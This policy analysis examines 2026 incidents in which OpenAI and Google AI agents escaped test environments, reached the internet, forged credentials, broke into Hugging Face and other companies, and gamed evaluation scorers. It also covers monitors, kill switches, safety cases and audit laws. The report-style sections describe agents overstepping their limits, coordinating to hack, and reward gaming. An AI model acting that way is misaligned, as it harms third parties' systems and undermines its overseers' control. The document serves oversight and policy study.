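OpenAI's fullest accounts of its internal models in 2026 are the incident reports it wrote after its agents went outside the boundaries set for them. The time it took for people outside the company to learn of the four main episodes varied widely.

| Event | Date | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-running model publishes results against instructions | By about 11 May | The public, 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
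| Agent activity at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| A model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | The public, by 27 September | A week at most |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* lists official websites in Australia, India, Canada and the United States among the targets OpenAI's agents probed or hacked.

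The 84 days alone do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the Australian incident or slow to tell the government. In the case of its long-running model, OpenAI knew what the model had done and took ten weeks or more to tell the public. In the Hugging Face case, it took nine days to connect its own agents with the break-in, then told Hugging Face the same day. An incident record should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the dates of the event and of each notification.

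### The model OpenAI withdrew from internal use

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. The model could work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff used it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

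In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up when their restricted environment blocked the submission. The new model spent an hour finding a way out of the environment and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the idea. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also built on it in another company's test.

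In a different task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and told its user that it was bypassing a security check. A monitor that reads the whole session can easily catch such behaviour, but OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Then it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

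Two of the misses show why that judgement matters. In one, the model tried and failed to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command to end every process it was permitted to end, but the command timed out. Both would meet Delaney and colleagues' deliberately low threshold for logging misbehaviour. OpenAI published no count of catches or misses, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate.

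When OpenAI disclosed all this on 20 July, some staff had already been using the model again for several weeks. Transformer pointed out that no law had required the company to withdraw it.

### Two months of warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that protect the public version.

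The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. Over time, such notes became a message board. The table combines that account with the dates in the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

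| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | Security staff took it offline and fixed known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
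| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the board | OpenAI had just rebuilt the service |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing the source |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started the investigation that led to Hugging Face a day later |

OpenAI's most serious failure was that information did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, and they let the evaluations resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

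The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI discovered the damage to Hugging Face almost by accident. Its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They then learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A complete register of internal models and their uses might have prevented that.

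### What the agents could do and what they were after

On the day OpenAI released its report, METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. It covers the agents' behaviour during the attack in detail, but its scope excluded the warnings of May and June and how OpenAI found out about the attack.

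The agents were able to carry out the attack partly because there were so many of them. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They divided the work, shared discoveries and pooled computing power from separate test runs. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, which are useful abilities in a research assistant. A report based on tests of individual agents would have understated what hundreds of them could do together.

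Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In late July, Fortune (2026) described models searching Hugging Face for the answers to their test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to find the answer keys.

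According to OpenAI's evidence, most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. Some had read the test's public documentation and concluded that they also had to show they had used the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to meet that requirement, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and the agents rarely gave up. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it also found that attempts to probe restricted systems had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

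Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still aimed to get the solution. Another paused before running code there, and a different agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. An agent's inclination to do harm could therefore depend on what other agents told it. Honeypot tests on single agents would not measure this, so reports on models that work in groups should include tests of groups.

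The agents had the opportunity because the internal safeguards were weaker than the public ones and because people did not act on what monitoring found. OpenAI claims that its products' system-level protections would have identified the activity as unsafe. This supports the IAPS guide's rule that a system with fewer safeguards than the public version needs a report. By the guide's definition, the agents' opportunity should have ended when monitoring detected them on 27 June, but it lasted three more weeks.

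### What a quarterly report in June could have shown

From a report dated 30 June, a regulator could have learned that OpenAI had withdrawn one internal model for getting around restrictions, that agents using other models had reached the internet in May, and that an alert three days earlier had linked an evaluation to an unauthorised message board. The report could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but anyone who read those three facts together would probably have asked why the evaluation was still running.

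It could also have included the rising rate of probing during training, but OpenAI measured this only after the incident, with monitors it had improved in hindsight. The records already existed, though, and a duty to report misbehaviour as a rate would have given the company a reason to examine them.

It is less clear how much good the report would have done. Transformer reported that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the filings at California's Office of Emergency Services, and that the state cannot force a company to act on them. The break-in began 11 days after the end of June. The report would have helped mainly inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to collect several teams' findings and show them to senior staff before the outage of 5 July.

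When the guide's 14-day update would have arrived depends on which warning OpenAI counted as a significant unforeseen incident:

- If it had counted the internet access of 26 May, the update would have been due on 9 June, a month before the break-in.
- If it had counted the alert of 27 June, the update would have been due on 11 July, the day the break-in began.
- If it had counted the outage discovered on 5 July, the update would have been due on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

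The guide has no rule against resuming the evaluation before the update is complete, though in the last two cases such a rule would have been more useful than the update itself.

OpenAI's own rules did not fill the gap, because its *Preparedness Framework* restricts the release of models with "High" capabilities but requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the next level, "Critical". On 28 May, two days after the agents first reached the internet, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Code.

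### Were these critical safety incidents under California's law?

No injury, death or catastrophe is known to have resulted from these four cases. They could therefore qualify under SB 53 only if a model deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law's exclusion of tests designed to provoke such deception probably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. In ExploitGym, a model's task is to exploit the software it is given, not to deceive OpenAI or attack another company. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test with the safeguards off encourages a model to defeat controls, but on that reading developers would never have to report an escape from such a test.

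It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They deceived the company's systems by forging administrator credentials, but they also wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read. The law doesn't specify whether deceiving a computer system counts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and a regulator could cite those words as evidence of catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thought the incident did not seem to qualify. A court may agree, but there is a reasonable case for reporting the incident.

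If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state, which put the deadline at 4 August, counting from 20 July. If a regulator dated the discovery to 5 July, when OpenAI found that someone had taken over its service, the deadline would have been 20 July.

The other three cases are weaker:

- The long-running model was taking a test of its skill at training other models, so the exclusion doesn't apply. But it was open about getting around a check, and publishing a training method did not create a catastrophic risk.
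- The September model was in training, not under evaluation, so the exclusion doesn't apply there either. However, it only queried a chatbot, and it finally admitted to its user that it could not complete the task.
- The Medicare incident would have to involve deception of OpenAI as well as an increased catastrophic risk. Access to a government website is not enough.

Any report under SB 53 would have gone to California, not Australia. The law does not require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model, although notification was the more urgent need for both Hugging Face and the Australian government.

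### The pauses of August and the failure of 20 September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its next model, Astra, reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to carry out sophisticated attacks, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

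OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and the largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

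The rule failed its first known test. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. The clock times come from DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*:

- 09:50: the model gets an answer from outside.
- 10:02: the monitor raises an alert of the highest priority.
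- 10:05: a human reviewer acknowledges it.
- 12:34: staff stop the run by hand.

Under the August rule, the run should have ended by about 10:35. According to OpenAI, the automatic stop it had expected never happened, and this left people unsure whether the run was meant to end. The alert worked, but the response took two hours longer than the company's limit.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held on 20 September, and it may not have held before. According to DonanımHaber, OpenAI found earlier attempts of the same kind, some of which its systems had not properly detected.

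OpenAI abandoned the model, although its training had already penalised this behaviour correctly. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

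In June, staff could treat an agent on the internet as one more technical problem. In September, the same event contradicted an assumption written in the safety case, so the company stopped work across all its best models. The safety case had been wrong about the network, but it still worked the way Delaney and colleagues want safety cases to work.

### What OpenAI means by a safety case

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September. They rest on alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as intended, on containment and on monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures:

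- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, the mistake that Anthropic had made with three models.
- Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which they would stop.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Serious alerts should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically.

Alignment concerns motive, one of the guide's three factors, while containment and monitoring concern opportunity. The scheme does not depend on models lacking the third factor, means, which is sensible given the capabilities OpenAI's models had shown that summer.

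The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Yet *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by 9 November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries. OpenAI may have learned to write them in six weeks, or it may be using the name for a simpler form of approval, and publishing a few examples would show which is true.

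The approval is part of a system called Control Room. Each job gets a number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an order to stop, a job can produce output for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the jobs stop too.

The 35-second kill switch would have helped in September, when the automatic stop did not work, but not on 27 June, when people saw the alert and chose to let the evaluation continue. This is because the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor decides to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped jobs.

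OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its authority, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hoped to train further models from the same base, so the underlying model would remain in internal use but be missing from any record that covered only released models.

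By 1 December, OpenAI wanted similar rules for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how to enforce this. The two men want to set the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

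### How much the monitoring figures prove

OpenAI's expanded monitoring system uses probes to look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read the model's reasoning and actions, and investigating agents can review the full record before they call a person. When OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the escaped agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The system was running live during the 20 September incident and raised an alert within 15 minutes.

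OpenAI measured both results itself. The replay is the weaker evidence, because the company built the new monitoring after studying the July incident, so the monitoring ought to detect that incident. The replay also measured the time to an alert but not the time to a decision, even though OpenAI's staff had investigated two alerts before the break-in without preventing it.

The September alert is better evidence because nobody had arranged the event. But readers can infer little about the catch rate from one success, especially if the system had missed earlier attempts. Without a false-alarm rate, they also cannot tell how many other alerts the reviewer who responded in three minutes had to handle. OpenAI could make both figures more convincing by letting an outside group choose the episodes to replay, including some the designers had never seen.

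### The November account and the IAPS guide

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI promises more than the guide by Delaney and colleagues requires, because its review comes before staff start to use the model, whereas the guide allows 14 days for the update. OpenAI also treats internal deployment as a separate decision, which its 2025 Preparedness Framework did not do for models below the Critical level.

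OpenAI's basis for calling a model safe changes between the stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet be sure of the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on alignment, together with monitoring and system-level controls. In the guide's terms, the safety argument moves from opportunity towards motive when the model gets more access.

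The account is closer to a safety framework than to a risk report, because it mainly describes how OpenAI makes decisions about its models in general. Those decisions may go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee, whereas under the guide the safety case would go to a regulator.

The account seems to give much less information about human insiders than the guide calls for. IT之家's summary of the part on internal deployment lists the dangers as models that bypass restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. It mentions neither staff vetting nor the number of people with each kind of access. Some of the new controls would still hinder a dishonest employee. OpenAI has tightened access to model weights and reduced standing privileges, and a monitor that looks for leaks may catch an engineer who uses an agent to move files.

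OpenAI promises to monitor all internal deployments that use tools, but only "most" deployments overall. An employee could ask a model for advice on a pathogen without giving it any tools. One question in the guide is whether the company logs every interaction with its internal models. OpenAI's promise falls short of that for deployments without tools, where an insider could do harm just by asking questions.

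## Who checks what developers report

Nearly all the evidence about internal use at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves. A developer chooses the tests, holds the logs, and may face a delayed release or a lawsuit if the results are bad. Even an honest developer will probably look harder for mistakes in an alarming result than in a reassuring one. An outside check corrects for this only if the checker can see evidence the developer did not select and can tell someone outside the company about it.

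### Google's late confirmation

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies during a test in May. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, a security firm, ran the test. The model had to retrieve information from the software of an invented company, but a real company had the same name, and the model had internet access by mistake. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it found in public repositories.

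Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities, but did not tell the public until the newspaper contacted it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which researchers find flaws and report them to the affected organisation. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to look for flaws, and these three had not.

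Google's account may still be accurate, but the evidence for it is in the test logs. Google did not identify the model, saying only that it wasn't the newest one, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's staff were also using it at the time. California's SB 53 probably did not require a report, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

Google's silence also helped it look safer than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had already disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

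The case also shows the limits of outside testing. An Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the same security issues caused the incidents at the different developers, so one firm's mistakes affected four companies. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular found out what had happened, but it reported to its clients, who decided what to tell the public.

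### Illinois: an audit every year

The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Illinois has since created one through SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. The law uses the same size thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires a framework that covers internal use and regular summaries of any assessment of the resulting risk. It also requires every large developer to commission an independent audit each year from 1 January 2028.

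The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer can insist that the auditor read this material on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

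The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. This is narrower than asking whether the models are safe. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, promises to review each new model before most of its staff get access. An auditor could compare the dates of the reviews with the access logs and confirm that Calder kept its promise, without judging whether the reviews were any good.

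Section 10 could take the audit further because it repeats SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To test compliance, an auditor would have to compare the summaries Calder sends to the state with the evidence behind them. A thorough auditor could therefore find out whether any reassurances in the summaries were true.

The Act is less clear about whether the audit covers incident reporting. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, outside the audit's stated scope. But the Act lets developers comply with a federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, which suggests that the legislature expected Illinois's own audit to cover both. The Act is also inconsistent about whether regulators see the full audit report. It gives them access to the report "with redactions", but exempts unredacted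 copies in their possession from freedom of information requests.

Auditors may be hard to find. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The audits are also annual, so an auditor might not examine a period of internal use like the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview until many months later.

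### California: rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and the law specifies that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

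A developer that hires an organisation to check its reports chooses that organisation, pays it and negotiates what it may see. The criteria concern models "in operation", which could include models in internal use. The organisation must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but it need not report what it found at any company.

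SB 813 gives developers one reason to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from developing or using a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company whose internal model broke into someone else's network could cite such an audit in its defence.

The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must list in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, so if Calder refused to show its logs of internal use, the auditor would have to report the refusal. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so perhaps only Calder would read it.

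AB 1405 also bars auditors from judging their own work, and from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

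Citizen Portal reported that a supporter at a hearing on an earlier version of the bill compared AI audits with the financial audits that businesses depend on. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for AI audits or for judging auditors. The Chamber had a point. Accountants can check figures against agreed rules, but AI auditors have no agreed rule for how much evidence is enough to show that a model lacks a motive to cause harm. The final law allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only where suitable ones exist. But delaying all audits would not solve the problem, because auditors need practice to find out which standards work.

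### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

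The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor their models, including for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The accord has no rule on what the auditor may see, and it names only the board committee as a recipient of the findings. The accord's wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to monitoring "during training and deployment". That would include a model still in training, such as the OpenAI model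 that reached the internet nine days earlier. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators could watch staff use a new model before the developer had written a report about it. They could also notice when warnings failed to reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI in June.

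The independence of embedded evaluators would depend on the terms of their agreement with the company. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also limit what they examine, as OpenAI did when it restricted METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to seven days of events. METR also used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the site of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR got anything wrong, but it relied on the company under investigation for an important tool. An agreement on embedded evaluators should specify who pays for computing power, whether evaluators can open any log they choose, and whether they can publish without permission.

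| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | Who receives the findings | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All reasonably necessary material, unredacted | The developer; regulators and the public get a redacted copy | Yes, through the framework and the summaries |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a check | Whatever the two sides agree | No duty to share findings with the state | Possibly, if a model is "in operation" |
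| California AB 1405 | The developer, from registered auditors | No right of access, but the report must list gaps | The developer | Only if the audit's scope includes it |
| White House accord | The developer | No rule | The board committee | In training, yes; in staff use, unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Yes, if they can observe staff use |

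In every case the developer can choose who checks its reports. A regulator could change this without employing auditors itself, for example by assigning one from a list and billing the company.

### How much to publish

Public reports let outsiders compare companies and find mistakes. Reed and colleagues could identify what was missing from three developers' reports on biological tests only because the companies had published those reports. When METR challenged Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research, readers could compare the criticism with Anthropic's report. Only the people who receive a confidential report can scrutinise it in this way.

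The argument against publishing details is that they help attackers and competitors, and that models may read them. For example, critics can use Anthropic's figures on how much of its coding agent's work the monitor checks to estimate how often an isolated harmful action would go unnoticed. A dishonest engineer, or a model looking for a chance to act unseen, could make the same estimate. Removing the report from training data would not help much if the model can search the web.

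But this objection applies to some parts of a report more than others. A list of the actions that a monitor ignores would help an attacker evade it, but the monitor's overall false-alarm rate would be much less useful. Competitors would also learn little from that rate, though they might learn a lot from an account of how a company has automated its research. Google could have disclosed in July that a model had entered three companies, without naming the companies or describing the weaknesses the model used.

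A harder problem is that the developer decides what to redact. Illinois has much the same redaction rule as California, but auditors there see the full text. The simplest improvement would therefore be for the auditor to state whether anything redacted would change a reader's view of the risk. This would reveal no secrets and would make it harder for a company to remove a passage just because it was embarrassing.

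### Whether regulators can judge what they receive

Confidential reports are useful only if the recipient can understand them. A single adviser reviews California's filings. That adviser might notice that a developer had given a monitor's catch rate without its false-alarm rate, but would struggle to examine quarterly filings from several companies, each covering different models. In Illinois, the filings go to an agency that handles emergencies and homeland security.

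Illinois has a way to pay for expertise, because large developers must cover the cost of administering the Act. For comparison, California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of its auditor register, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If Illinois spent $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay only $1 million. Hiring may be harder, since the developers want the same specialists and can probably pay them more.

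The states could also share the work of checking internal-use summaries, because the companies will send them similar ones. New York's law allows this, but Illinois's sharing provision covers only reports of critical safety incidents, so the Illinois agency may be unable to ask a better-staffed regulator for a second opinion on a summary.

### What whistleblowers add

Auditors and regulators can miss a problem because they do not know which records to ask for. An employee may know that a log is incomplete or that managers ignored a warning. In Illinois, staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report such concerns to the agency, the attorney general or a federal authority, and the developer is not allowed to retaliate.

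Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these protections as stronger than California's. They are stronger in giving access to the attorney general's workplace hotline, but both laws require an anonymous internal channel and quarterly reports to directors. California's law is stronger in letting covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal costs, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Illinois's Act creates no such right, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act.

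The special protections in Illinois also cover only employees whose job involves these risks. A contractor who noticed that the biological filters were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms would probably not have qualified. The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists either, although a newspaper revealed the Gemini break-ins.

The Act does not list the independent auditor among the people an employee can safely speak to. A Calder engineer who told the auditor that someone had deleted a week of monitoring logs might have no protection under the Act, but she would if she told the attorney general. Adding auditors to the list would take only a small amendment and would help them find problems that do not appear in the company's documents.
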